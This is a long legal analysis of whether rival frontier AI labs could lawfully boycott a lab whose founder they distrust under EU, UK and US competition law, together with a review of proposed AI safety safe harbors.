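The firms must prove all four conditions, and the gains must outweigh the harm to competition. A to D might call safer AI a form of technical progress, but they would struggle to show that users got a fair share of the benefit. The Court requires a positive impact on all users in the markets concerned, and those users include E's customers, who would lose their supplier.

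The European Commission, which enforces Article 101 alongside national authorities, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. British fines have the same limit, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). A lab with $20 billion in annual worldwide revenue could face a fine of up to $2 billion in either jurisdiction.

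### The banks that closed a competitor's accounts

The European case closest to the example is *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013). Akcenta, a Czech company that exchanged currency for business customers, needed bank accounts to move their money in and out of Slovakia. In 2007 three large Slovak banks closed its accounts and agreed not to open new ones. The Slovak competition authority concluded that the banks had colluded because Akcenta was reducing their profits, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-68/12* (2013). The three banks held 56% of the market for current accounts, according to slides on the case by Nosa.

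The authority's evidence included a meeting on May 10, 2007, and the emails that followed it. According to the *Acórdão do Tribunal de Justiça (Décima Secção)* (2013), the Portuguese version of the full judgment, each bank had agreed to drop Akcenta only if the others did too, because it might otherwise lose some customers to whichever bank kept Akcenta's accounts. The authority fined the banks about €10.2 million in total.

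The banks replied that Akcenta had no Slovak license for its business. Slovenská sporiteľňa, one of the three, argued that a company operating illegally was not a competitor the law should protect. It was unclear whether Akcenta needed a license. A Czech government office thought it didn't because it dealt with Slovak customers only by telephone, while the office's Slovak counterpart thought it did because it used agents in Slovakia. The Slovak central bank later fined Akcenta €35,000 for trading without a license in 2008 and 2009, but the central bank's board canceled the fine, and the time limit for imposing another had passed.

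The Court of Justice held that Akcenta's alleged illegality was irrelevant. The banks' agreement had the object of restricting competition, and Article 101 protects the structure of the market as well as the interests of individual competitors. The Court added that enforcing legal requirements is the job of public authorities, and that the dispute over Akcenta's license showed how complex these questions can be.

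Slovenská sporiteľňa also asked for an exemption under Article 101(3), arguing that removing an illegal operator protected healthy competition. The Court answered that the bank had addressed only one of the four conditions for an exemption. It added that even if the banks had wanted to make Akcenta obey Slovak law, they should have complained to the authorities rather than "take it upon themselves to eliminate the competing undertaking from the market" (English text quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *CJEU prevents competitors from taking the law into their hands*).

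The Slovak Supreme Court then upheld the fines on Slovenská sporiteľňa and a second bank, VÚB, in 2013. The third bank, ČSOB, had won its case in 2011, but the authority fined it again. In November 2017 the Supreme Court confirmed the full fine of about €3.2 million, according to the Antimonopoly Office of the Slovak Republic's *Supreme Court upheld AMO´s decision on cartel agreement in banking sector*.

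### What the ruling means for A to D

A to D would have a weaker excuse than the banks, which could at least cite a licensing law. EU law does not require the person who controls an AI lab to have a good character, so the labs would be enforcing a standard of their own. If competitors may not decide whether a firm needs a license, a court is unlikely to let them decide what X might do with a powerful model.

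In the EU, the labs could take some complaints to the Commission, which has power under the AI Act to supervise general-purpose models. If A to D reported evidence that E had concealed a serious safety failure, the Commission could act on the failure but could not remove X for being untrustworthy. US law has the same gap, and the Supreme Court did not let the Fashion Originators' Guild use a boycott to fill a gap in the law.

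The law is less clear about firms that complain first and then boycott. The Court mentioned that none of the banks had challenged Akcenta's legality before the investigation. In *The Slovak bank cartel* (2014), the law firm Kinstellar considered whether this left some leeway for firms that had, but thought a boycott by them was unlikely to be approved. VÚB told the Slovak Supreme Court that it had alerted the financial police about Akcenta, and it still lost.

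Sanchez-Graells, a legal academic, welcomed the ruling but thought it might be too blunt for extreme cases, where failing to react could irreversibly change a market or harm a more important interest. A to D would say that X is such a case. But he suggested applying Article 101(3) more flexibly, so the labs would still have to explain why they needed a boycott rather than something less restrictive.

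Staying silent on the video call could also be risky for D's chief executive. Slovenská sporiteľňa said that its employee had only gathered information at the banks' meeting and had no authority to agree to anything. The Court held that it did not matter whether he had formal authority. It added that a company that attends such a meeting must publicly distance itself from the plan or report it to the authorities, or judges may treat its attendance as tacit approval.

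### Rules that serve a public aim

The Court has been more tolerant of some rules that professions and sports bodies adopt. In *Wouters* (2002), it accepted a Dutch bar association rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two swimmers challenged Olympic anti-doping rules after testing positive. The Court upheld the rules even though they limited who could compete.

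Under these cases, a rule falls outside Article 101(1) if it serves a legitimate public aim, uses means that are genuinely necessary, and restricts competition no more than the aim requires. *Changing the law without admitting it* (2024), a commentary in the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, explains that this exception lets a private regulator rely on wider interests than Article 101(3) covers. The anti-doping rules, for example, protected athletes' health and the fairness of sporting competition. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to weigh an aim of that kind in *Professional Engineers*.

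On December 21, 2023, the Court ruled that this exception does not cover restrictions by object. The main case concerned the European Super League, a proposed football competition outside the control of FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football. Any new competition between clubs needed their approval, and they threatened to penalize clubs and players who joined one without it. Because FIFA and UEFA also ran competitions, they were deciding whether a competitor could enter. According to *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football*, Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court, had thought the bodies could justify refusing to recognize the league. The Court disagreed. It accepted that football may need approval rules, but held that these rules restricted competition by object if, as the Spanish court hearing the dispute had reported, they lacked clear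 criteria and fair procedures. The rules' public aim could then justify them only under the stricter conditions of Article 101(3).

The same day, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the International Skating Union, which could penalize speed skaters for entering events it had not authorized. It wrote that letting a business decide which others may compete with it creates a conflict of interest. A body with that power must therefore:

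- publish clear and precise criteria before it applies them;
- ask of outsiders nothing that it does not ask of itself, and nothing that they cannot realistically meet;
- keep any penalty in proportion to the offense;
- allow an effective review of its decisions.

An industry body that excluded E because its members distrusted X would fail the first of these requirements immediately.

In 2026 the Court confirmed that the public-aim exception still exists and left some flexibility in its limits. *CD Tondela* concerned Portuguese football clubs that had agreed during the pandemic not to hire one another's players. The Court held that context might change the assessment of such an agreement, even though it can look plainly anticompetitive, according to Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU Next Wave on Sports and Competition*. The law firm Ashurst notes that the exception still does not apply to restrictions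 by object. In *ROGON*, the Court held that the exception can cover a football federation's rules for players' agents, who are not members of the federation. A security rule that an AI body applied to non-members might therefore qualify too, if the body could justify it.

### The guidance for competitors who cooperate

The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, include a chapter on exchanging information that would be the natural starting point for labs that pool threat data. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) summarizes that chapter along with newer rulings. The chapter on sustainability may be a better model for safety standards. Under it, an environmental standard is unlikely to break Article 101 if, among other conditions, any competitor can help set it, no firm has to adopt it, and firms that do can go further.

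Firms may also agree to respect precise prohibitions in binding treaties, such as bans on child labor, even where a state fails to enforce them. Such an agreement comes close to the private enforcement that the Slovak banks attempted, but it depends on governments having already agreed on the prohibition, and they have not agreed on who is fit to control an AI lab.

Companies with a novel question can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, which does not bind courts. The procedure dates from 2004, but the Commission issued its first letters in 2025, to two groups of competitors. Both projects involved joint negotiating or purchasing and were open and voluntary, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment*. A to D could reasonably ask for a letter about a shared database of jailbreaks. They would be much less likely to get one approving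 the exclusion of a named competitor.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further in its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements. Normally, an agreement must benefit the consumers it affects, but for agreements that fight climate change, the CMA counts benefits to all UK consumers. It also invites firms to discuss their plans with it, and does not expect to fine them if they were open and it raised no objection.

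A similar policy for AI would let labs count the protection of people who never buy a model as a benefit. O'Keefe's market-failure argument leaves those people out. The policy would help a joint testing standard much more than a boycott, because the labs would still have to show that their restrictions were indispensable and left enough competition.

Neither the European Commission nor the CMA appears to have published guidance on cooperation over AI safety. The CMA's March 2026 post, *AI and collusion*, discusses how algorithms and AI might help firms collude. The CMA has written guidance for a single sector before, as it did for universities, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The nearest official statement may be a joint one by British, EU and U.S. authorities in July 2024. Its principles for AI markets included discouraging exclusionary tactics, as UKTN (2024) reported.

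### The five acts under European law

Suppose that A to D also hold 80% of frontier-model sales in the EU. If they pressed cloud providers, chip makers and investors to drop E, a court there would almost certainly find a restriction by object, because they would be trying to cut a competitor off from something it needs, as the Slovak banks did. Their fear of X would not change that. A U.S. court would probably reach the same result, but E's lawyers would have to argue that the per se rule still covered the agreement.

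A joint refusal to sell model access to E is riskier in Europe. The banks that refused to serve Akcenta withheld only their own services and didn't recruit any outside supplier, but they still lost. A to D could argue that Akcenta couldn't operate without bank accounts, while E has its own models. If the court accepted that distinction, E would have to prove an effect on competition.

European law could help A to D more than U.S. law would when they control access to threat information and to the industry body. Suppose the body adopted the audit rule, met the Court's conditions from the skating case, and turned E away for failing the audit. The body could argue under *Wouters* that the rule protected the public from stolen or misused models. A U.S. court would ask how the rule served the members' joint work or their customers.

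As in the United States, publicly declaring that the rival lab's leader is unfit would be fairly safe legally, unless the declaration threatened those who dealt with the lab. In the Super League case, the EU Court of Justice treated the football bodies' public threat of penalties as a way of carrying out their illegal rules.

British law would usually give the same answers. Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 closely follows Article 101, and section 9 contains the exemption. British courts must generally follow EU rulings from before 2021, including *Slovenská sporiteľňa* and *Wouters*, but may depart from the 2023 rulings. A British judge could therefore consider a public aim in a case where an EU judge would refuse. But in *Achilles v. Network Rail* (2019), the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected safety as a reason for making railway suppliers use a single provider of safety checks,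 because other providers could also do them.

The clearest difference is in damages. If the boycott cost E $2 billion in Europe, E could recover $2 billion plus interest, not the trebled $6 billion available in the United States, because EU rules forbid multiple damages. If E collected all of it from D, D could make A, B and C pay their shares, which a US defendant cannot do under *Texas Industries*.

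## What can labs lawfully do about a distrusted rival under present US law?

Asking the government to act against X is the best-protected thing labs A to D can do together. They can also criticize X in public and run joint safety projects that leave E out for a good reason, although both carry more risk. Each lab also remains free to decide on its own to stop dealing with E. But the four cannot lawfully agree among themselves to shun E until X gives up control. The few laws that let competitors restrain trade together require a public official to approve or supervise the arrangement.

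### Asking the government to act

Around 1950, 24 railroads in the eastern United States were losing freight to trucks. They hired a public relations firm, which campaigned for tighter laws on heavy trucks and passed off its own material as the opinions of independent civic groups. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued, and the trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy their competitors.

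In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a group of railroads, holding that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from jointly seeking a law, even one that would create a monopoly. Justice Black reasoned that officials need to hear what people want, and that those who stand to gain often supply much of the information. He thought the railroads' deception was reprehensible but irrelevant under the Sherman Act. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the same protection covers joint efforts to influence executive officials, and the rule is now called the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine.

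A to D could therefore hire a lobbyist together, agree on a draft bill and ask Congress to let a federal agency decide who may control a frontier lab. They could do this even if E was the only lab likely to fail the test, and even if they hoped to win its customers. They could model the bill on the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, which lets federal regulators block someone from taking control of a bank because of that person's "competence, experience, or integrity". An AI version would also have to cover founders like X who already control their labs.

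Labs have a right to ask the government to act against a rival, but the government cannot lawfully do everything they might ask. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. Under that ban, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for a Communist Party member to serve as a union officer, in *United States v. Brown* (1965). Congress could set a general standard and let an agency apply it after a hearing, but a law barring a named person from running a particular lab would probably be unconstitutional.

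Informal help from an official would raise a First Amendment problem. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group proceed with a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views. If A to D persuaded an official to pressure E's cloud providers, and the official's real objection was to X's politics, E might have a similar claim against the official.

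The labs would lose their own protection if they used lobbying as a cover for harming E directly. The Court said the result could differ if a campaign were a "mere sham" for interfering with a competitor's business, and nobody had found that the railroads tried directly to persuade anyone not to use trucks. Some of E's customers might leave after reading A to D's advertisements for the bill. The labs would stay protected even if they welcomed that, because the loss would be a side effect of seeking a law. But an advertisement that told readers to cancel their contracts with E could fall outside the protection, because it would ask customers rather than Congress to act.

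Competitors can also abuse official procedures. In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), one group of highway carriers accused another of jointly opposing its applications for operating rights, all the way through rehearings and appeals. The U.S. Supreme Court let the case go forward. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the right of petition does not necessarily protect companies that combine to deter others from "free and unlimited access" to agencies and courts. A to D could safely send a regulator well-documented evidence of a safety failure at E. They would take a much bigger risk by paying lawyers to oppose every building permit, power connection and government contract E applied for, whatever the merits.

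E may be able to use even genuine lobbying as evidence. The Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge may admit protected lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct. Suppose A to D told a Senate committee that the industry would be "healthier with four labs", and a month later all four stopped selling to E. E could not sue over the testimony, but a jury might hear it in a suit over the refusal to sell.

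### Criticizing X in public

A joint statement that X is unfit would carry little antitrust risk unless it urged others to drop E, so the main danger is a defamation suit. As a public figure, X would have to prove that the labs made a false statement of fact and either knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. "We would not trust X with this technology" is an opinion that is hard to prove false. "X ordered staff to skip the safety tests in March" is a factual claim, and the labs should have documents to support it. An opinion can also create defamation risk if it implies undisclosed facts, as in "if you knew what we know, you would not trust X either."

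Labs that send the accusation to the government instead of the press could still be sued for libel. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), a man who wanted to become a federal prosecutor sued over letters to President Reagan that allegedly accused him of misconduct. The Supreme Court held that the right to petition did not give the letter writer absolute immunity. A to D would face the same risk if they wrote to the President about X's fitness, though testimony to a congressional committee usually has stronger protection.

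A court would not triple X's damages for defamation, although it might add punitive damages. X might also hesitate to sue for fear of having to hand over private messages. So the labs would probably risk less by publishing a careful, documented criticism than by joining a quiet boycott. Writing separate statements would further reduce the antitrust risk, since a joint one would show that the four had been discussing E.

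### Boycotts with a political aim

The First Amendment protects some boycotts. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to press business and government leaders for racial equality. They read the names of neighbors who kept shopping there aloud at a church and published them in a newspaper. The merchants sued, and a state judge held nearly all the defendants liable for seven years of lost business. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment and held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. But the Court said that governments may still stop businesses from joining together to suppress competition.

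Competitors tested that limit in Washington, D.C. In the early 1980s, about 100 private lawyers handled most cases in which the city paid for a poor defendant's lawyer. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. When the mayor told them in 1983 that he sympathized but had no money for a raise, they agreed to refuse new cases starting September 6, and about 90% of the regular lawyers did. Within ten days, officials thought the criminal courts were near collapse, and the city soon raised the rate to $35.

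In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against court-appointed defense lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had boycotted new cases to get higher pay. It held the boycott illegal even assuming that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the raise had given defendants better lawyers. An administrative law judge had wanted to dismiss the FTC's complaint because he thought the boycott had done no harm, but the FTC found that it would cost the city $4 million to $5 million a year.

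The lawyers had argued that *Noerr* protected their boycott because they wanted the city to pass a law. The Court answered that in *Noerr* any restraint on the truckers would have resulted from the law, whereas the lawyers restrained trade to get a law passed. Their boycott would have done the same harm while it lasted even if the city had never acted. The Court also refused to create an exception for boycotts that express a political message, because every boycott involves telling the target "we will not do business until you do what we ask." But it said the lawyers' publicity and lobbying were fully protected.

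If A to D refused to sell E access to their models until Congress passed a law on founder control, they would be in much the same position as the lawyers. They would argue that they only want X to leave, whereas the lawyers wanted more money. This difference matters to which rule a court would apply, since the lawyers had in effect fixed a price, but it probably wouldn't bring A to D within *Claiborne*. The Court said that *Claiborne* does not apply to competitors who "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition in the boycotted market", and A to D would profit from E's decline whether or not they wanted to.

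People who don't compete with E have much more legal freedom to boycott it. A churches' association or a group of university researchers could refuse to use E's models until Congress acted, and labs A to D could publish the facts that persuaded them. But if the labs paid for the campaign or decided when it would end, E would argue that the boycott was really the labs' own.

### Joint research and standards

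Congress has reduced the legal risk of some joint work other than lobbying or protest. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which extended a 1984 law, covers joint ventures for research, testing and production, including exchanges of research information. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, even in a suit under state antitrust law. If members notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The members may recover their legal fees if they win against a claim that was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

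Suppose labs A to D contract to build a shared test for hidden flaws in models, and they leave out lab E because it refused to protect the test data. They notify the agencies within the 90 days required by the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and the government publishes their names and a description of the project. Business customers then start to insist on the test, and E loses $300 million in sales. If E proved that its exclusion was unreasonable, the labs would owe $300 million rather than the usual triple damages of $900 million, before interest and costs. A court might well have applied the rule of reason without the act, so the lower damages would be the main benefit.

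The law excludes much of what A to D want to do. Felstead points out that it does not cover agreements that restrict how members sell or provide their products, or that divide up a market. If the contract for the shared test also forbade members to sell E model access, E could still seek triple damages for that promise. Pressing cloud providers to drop E would be even further from what the law covers, because it has nothing to do with building a test. Felstead also notes that the rule-of-reason provision protects people who make or perform a contract, so informal cooperation might not qualify. Holland & Knight calls the protection "only partial" for labs that want to slow development together, and it is no more complete for labs that want to exclude a rival.

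The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the same benefits to bodies that write voluntary technical standards, provided they have open and balanced procedures, due process and a way to appeal. A body whose members could vote E out because they distrusted X would have trouble meeting those conditions.

The 2004 law also protects the standards body but not the competitors who take part in it. If labs A to D used a standards body to write a rule that kept E's models off the market, the body might owe E $300 million and the labs $900 million for the same loss. The difference discourages labs from excluding a rival through an association, but it may also discourage them from sending their best engineers to write honest safety standards.

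### Asking the agencies first

Labs A to D could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, but only before starting the boycott, because the department considers only proposed conduct. They would describe the plan in writing and supply any documents the department requested. The department could then say that it does not presently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say.

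The Justice Department's reply can take months. Since the 1990s it has tried to answer some requests, including those about joint ventures and information sharing, within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the information it needs. Complex requests can take longer, partly because officials often interview customers and competitors. The department and the FTC can move faster, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they promised answers on public health projects within seven days. Even seven days would be too slow for a lab that discovers an attack on its models and needs to warn others within hours, so it would help to get a letter covering warnings in general before any attack.

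The FTC's advisory opinions work in a similar way. The commissioners generally answer only questions that are new and substantial or of significant public interest, and staff may answer others. The FTC can withdraw an opinion, but it will not normally pursue a company for acting in good faith on the commissioners' advice. A staff opinion gives less protection because it does not bind the commissioners.

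Neither kind of answer would stop E, its customers or a state attorney general from suing. The Justice Department's letter states only its present intention, which it can change. But the department has said that it has never brought criminal charges over a plan that a company fully and truthfully disclosed in a request, which would reassure executives worried about prison more than it would reassure shareholders.

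Asking the department also carries a risk, because it normally publishes both the request and its answer. If A to D asked whether they could cut E off until X gave up control, the department would almost certainly refuse to approve the plan, and E would have a written description of it. Felstead suggests that labs had not asked even about safety collaboration because they feared the department would decline to state its intentions, leaving them more uncertain than before. A request limited to exchanging jailbreak reports, with a plan for warning non-members, would have a much better chance of approval.

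Companies could once get some reassurance without asking the agencies for it. The agencies' joint guidelines from 2000 included a "safety zone" for most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, and another for research where at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Neither zone would have helped A to D much, because they have 80% of the market and E may be their only comparable rival.

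### Bodies that the government supervises

In finance, Congress lets an industry body bar people from working in the industry. FINRA, which regulates U.S. brokerage firms, can fine, suspend, or permanently ban a member firm's employee. The person can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then to a federal court, as Thomas (2026) describes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Federal securities law also lists events that can disqualify a person, including some criminal convictions within the past ten years and bans by other regulators. A brokerage firm generally needs FINRA's approval before one person acquires 25% or more of it.

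This is the closest American system to the one that A to D want. Unlike a boycott, it leaves disciplinary cases to FINRA's staff rather than a broker's competitors, and the grounds for those cases are mostly things that a person has done. Other firms' predictions of misconduct would not cause someone in X's position to lose a brokerage firm.

Close supervision by a federal regulator can bar an antitrust suit. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that the Exchange's members charged on smaller trades. Price fixing is normally illegal per se, but the Supreme Court held that the SEC's power over commission rates barred the suit. The SEC had supervised the rates for years and had abolished fixed commissions shortly before the decision.

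In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of forcing buyers of popular new shares to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court blocked the suit because the SEC had authority over the conduct and was using it, and because antitrust courts might punish banks for cooperation that securities law allowed. The Court also considered how central the conduct was to the securities markets.

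An AI body would have none of this today, because Congress has not told any agency to supervise how frontier labs regulate one another. An official's informal approval would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known about their program to keep gasoline prices up, but the Supreme Court said officials could not grant immunity by tacitly approving it. Labs that want the "government mediation" Dario Amodei has proposed would need to find out whether the mediator had legal power to approve their agreement.

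State governments can also shield private conduct from antitrust law if they supervise it closely enough. Under a doctrine from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Sherman Act does not forbid restraints that a state itself imposes. North Carolina's dental board tried to use that protection after it decided that only dentists should whiten teeth. Six of its eight members were practicing dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering other providers to stop, and it wrote to shopping malls suggesting that they evict whitening kiosks.

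In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because active competitors controlled it and the state did not supervise them. For such a board to be immune, a state supervisor who is not in the same business must actually review the substance of its decisions and have the power to veto or change them. If a state created an AI safety board and gave seats to A to D, the board could not tell cloud providers to drop E and claim immunity just because the state had created it. A state official with no stake in the industry would have to examine the evidence about E and approve the order.

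Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to copy the FINRA model for AI. A new federal agency would supervise the Frontier Model Forum, and every lab above certain thresholds would have to join. The Forum could write testing rules, suspend a model and, in extreme cases, stop a lab from operating. The agency would have the final say over the Forum's rules and penalties. Each lab would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors.

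Thomas acknowledges that established firms can write rules that protect themselves, but he thinks new labs would have less to fear from this than small brokerage firms do. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so complying with the rules would add little to the cost. But E has already built its models and could still lose its business to a hostile board. Thomas recommends strong independent directors and an agency willing to intervene, and E would depend heavily on both. The proposed penalties are for labs that break safety rules. If Congress also wanted founders to be judged, it would have to say so, and it would do better to give that decision to the agency than to the labs on the board.

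*Governing AI Without Agencies* suggests that federal buyers could strengthen self-regulation in the meantime by tying their purchases to benchmarks. If E failed a security benchmark, the government could decline to buy from it, since the government would be choosing its own supplier. A to D would still have no immunity if they then agreed with each other to stop dealing with E.

### Agreements for national defense

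Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government mobilize industry, lets the President work with companies on voluntary agreements for national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense to federal and state antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

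The power in section 708 is still in force because the section is one of a few provisions of the Defense Production Act that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the act's other authorities lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them that November and later extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

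Labs A to D could suggest an agreement, but the government would have to initiate and approve it. The President must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. A senior official then has to certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Officials take part in the meetings and keep records. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

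The strongest case would be an agreement to protect models from theft by foreign governments. A to D could share evidence of attacks and plan a joint response with cloud providers. If E refused to secure its systems, the others might withhold the most sensitive evidence from it under the agreement, and the defense would probably cover that. In principle, the government could go further and approve a term under which cloud providers would stop serving any lab that failed a security inspection.

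An agreement to shun E until X left would be much harder to approve. The Attorney General would have to explain why the government could not demand better security from E or restrict what X could see. The labs would lose the defense if they went beyond the approved terms. For example, if the agreement let them withhold attack data and they also stopped selling E access to their models, E could sue over the lost access. It could even sue over the lost data if it could show that the labs had withheld it in order to violate the antitrust laws.

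## Would the proposed safe harbors cover shutting out a rival, and should they?

The main bill before Congress would probably not protect A to D if they shunned E because of X's character, but its wording would let them argue otherwise. Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, in July 2026. It would protect AI companies that share information about certain security risks or jointly delay their models. Its ban on boycotts applies to the information sharing but not to the delays. Antitrust officials who served under presidents of both parties have been skeptical of exemptions even for ordinary safety work, and a right to exclude a competitor would go much further.

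### How earlier exemptions treated boycotts

The bill's drafters followed a model from cybersecurity. In the early 2010s, some companies hesitated to warn competitors about hackers because their lawyers told them sharing information might break antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing. According to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, the statement concerned technical material, such as the signatures of known attacks, and not prices, customers or business plans. But it could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, and they remained uncertain. As Just Security recounts, Congress responded 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

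Under that act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats, or by helping one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Congress specified that nothing in the act permits price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotting, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The act also gives no company a right to a warning because another company got one. If A told B about an attack and did not tell E, E could not complain under the act. If A to D agreed never to warn E, E could call that a boycott, and the act would not protect A to D.

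The 2015 act is also an unreliable protection for AI labs. It covers traditional cybersecurity, so a warning that a model can help design a biological virus would probably fall outside it. The act expired after ten years, at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, so a lab would have to check that it was in force on the day it shared anything.

An older exemption treats boycotts similarly. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most of the insurance business to state regulators and largely exempts it from federal antitrust law, but the Sherman Act still applies to any agreement to boycott, coerce or intimidate. Congress had in mind *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), in which prosecutors accused nearly 200 fire insurance companies of fixing rates and cutting non-members off from reinsurance, the insurance that insurers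 buy to cover their own risks. A small insurer without reinsurance would have been in much the same position as E without computing power.

The Supreme Court later considered what counts as a boycott under the insurance law in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Justice Scalia distinguished a boycott from a joint demand for particular terms in a particular deal. In a boycott, he wrote, firms refuse unrelated business as leverage to get what they want. If A to D refused to share attack data with any lab that would not encrypt it, their demand would concern the data itself. If they refused to sell E model access until X gave up 55% of the votes, they would be using one deal to force a change in something else. Neither the 2015 act nor the 2026 bill defines "boycotting", so a judge might borrow Scalia's distinction, in which case the word would describe A to D's plan very well.

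### Guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC could offer some protection without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented, which gave supporters of new guidelines some hope. The agencies later asked the public what should replace them, and several organizations, including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, urged them to address AI security.

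Progress on the collaboration guidelines has been slow. In March 2026 Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called clear and stable guidance a "critical feature" of enforcement (Eichelberger, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*, 2026). In April he said the department wanted American AI companies to succeed without breaking the law on information sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In July the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By September Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, was running the division, and the department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The agencies do not appear to have published a draft.

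Relying on guidance from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division carries some risk, because a new head could withdraw it. The division's previous head stepped down in February, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In November, the department also announced a task force on "super intelligence". The task force's planned work includes guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI, but none of the six tasks listed in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* mentions antitrust protection for labs.

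Even generous guidelines could not legalize a boycott of E. Mondaq gives a useful comparison, an FTC statement from January 2025 about an existing antitrust exemption for workers who organize. The FTC could explain how it read that exemption, but it could not create a new one. Likewise, guidelines could not create an exemption for AI companies. They might persuade a judge that A to D could pool jailbreak reports, since judges sometimes give weight to the agencies' views. But E could still sue over its cloud contracts, and the judge would apply the Sherman Act.

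### What the 2026 bill would protect

Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsor the Senate bill. Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, lead the House version. Google and several trade and AI policy groups support the bill, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff.

The protections depend on a list of "covered" risks. In the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, these are the potential for AI to:

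1. be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by a "covered nation", or by an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
2. substantially help someone to develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
3. disrupt critical infrastructure, with a probable significant impact on security or public health;
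4. substantially reduce the ability of those responsible for it to oversee, control or shut it down;
5. improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
6. be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or that benefits a covered nation or an entity that it owns, controls or directs.

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

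The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, to deal with a covered risk. They could also agree to reduce a covered risk by delaying or otherwise limiting the release, use, development or training of AI. Before starting a joint delay or limit, they would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for his approval.

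A company relying on either protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other aim. That is stricter than the test in *Wilk*, which allowed the doctors other motives as long as concern for patients was the main one. A company that received shared information would also need internal controls to keep its staff from using it for other purposes, such as pitching customers on a competitor's security failures.

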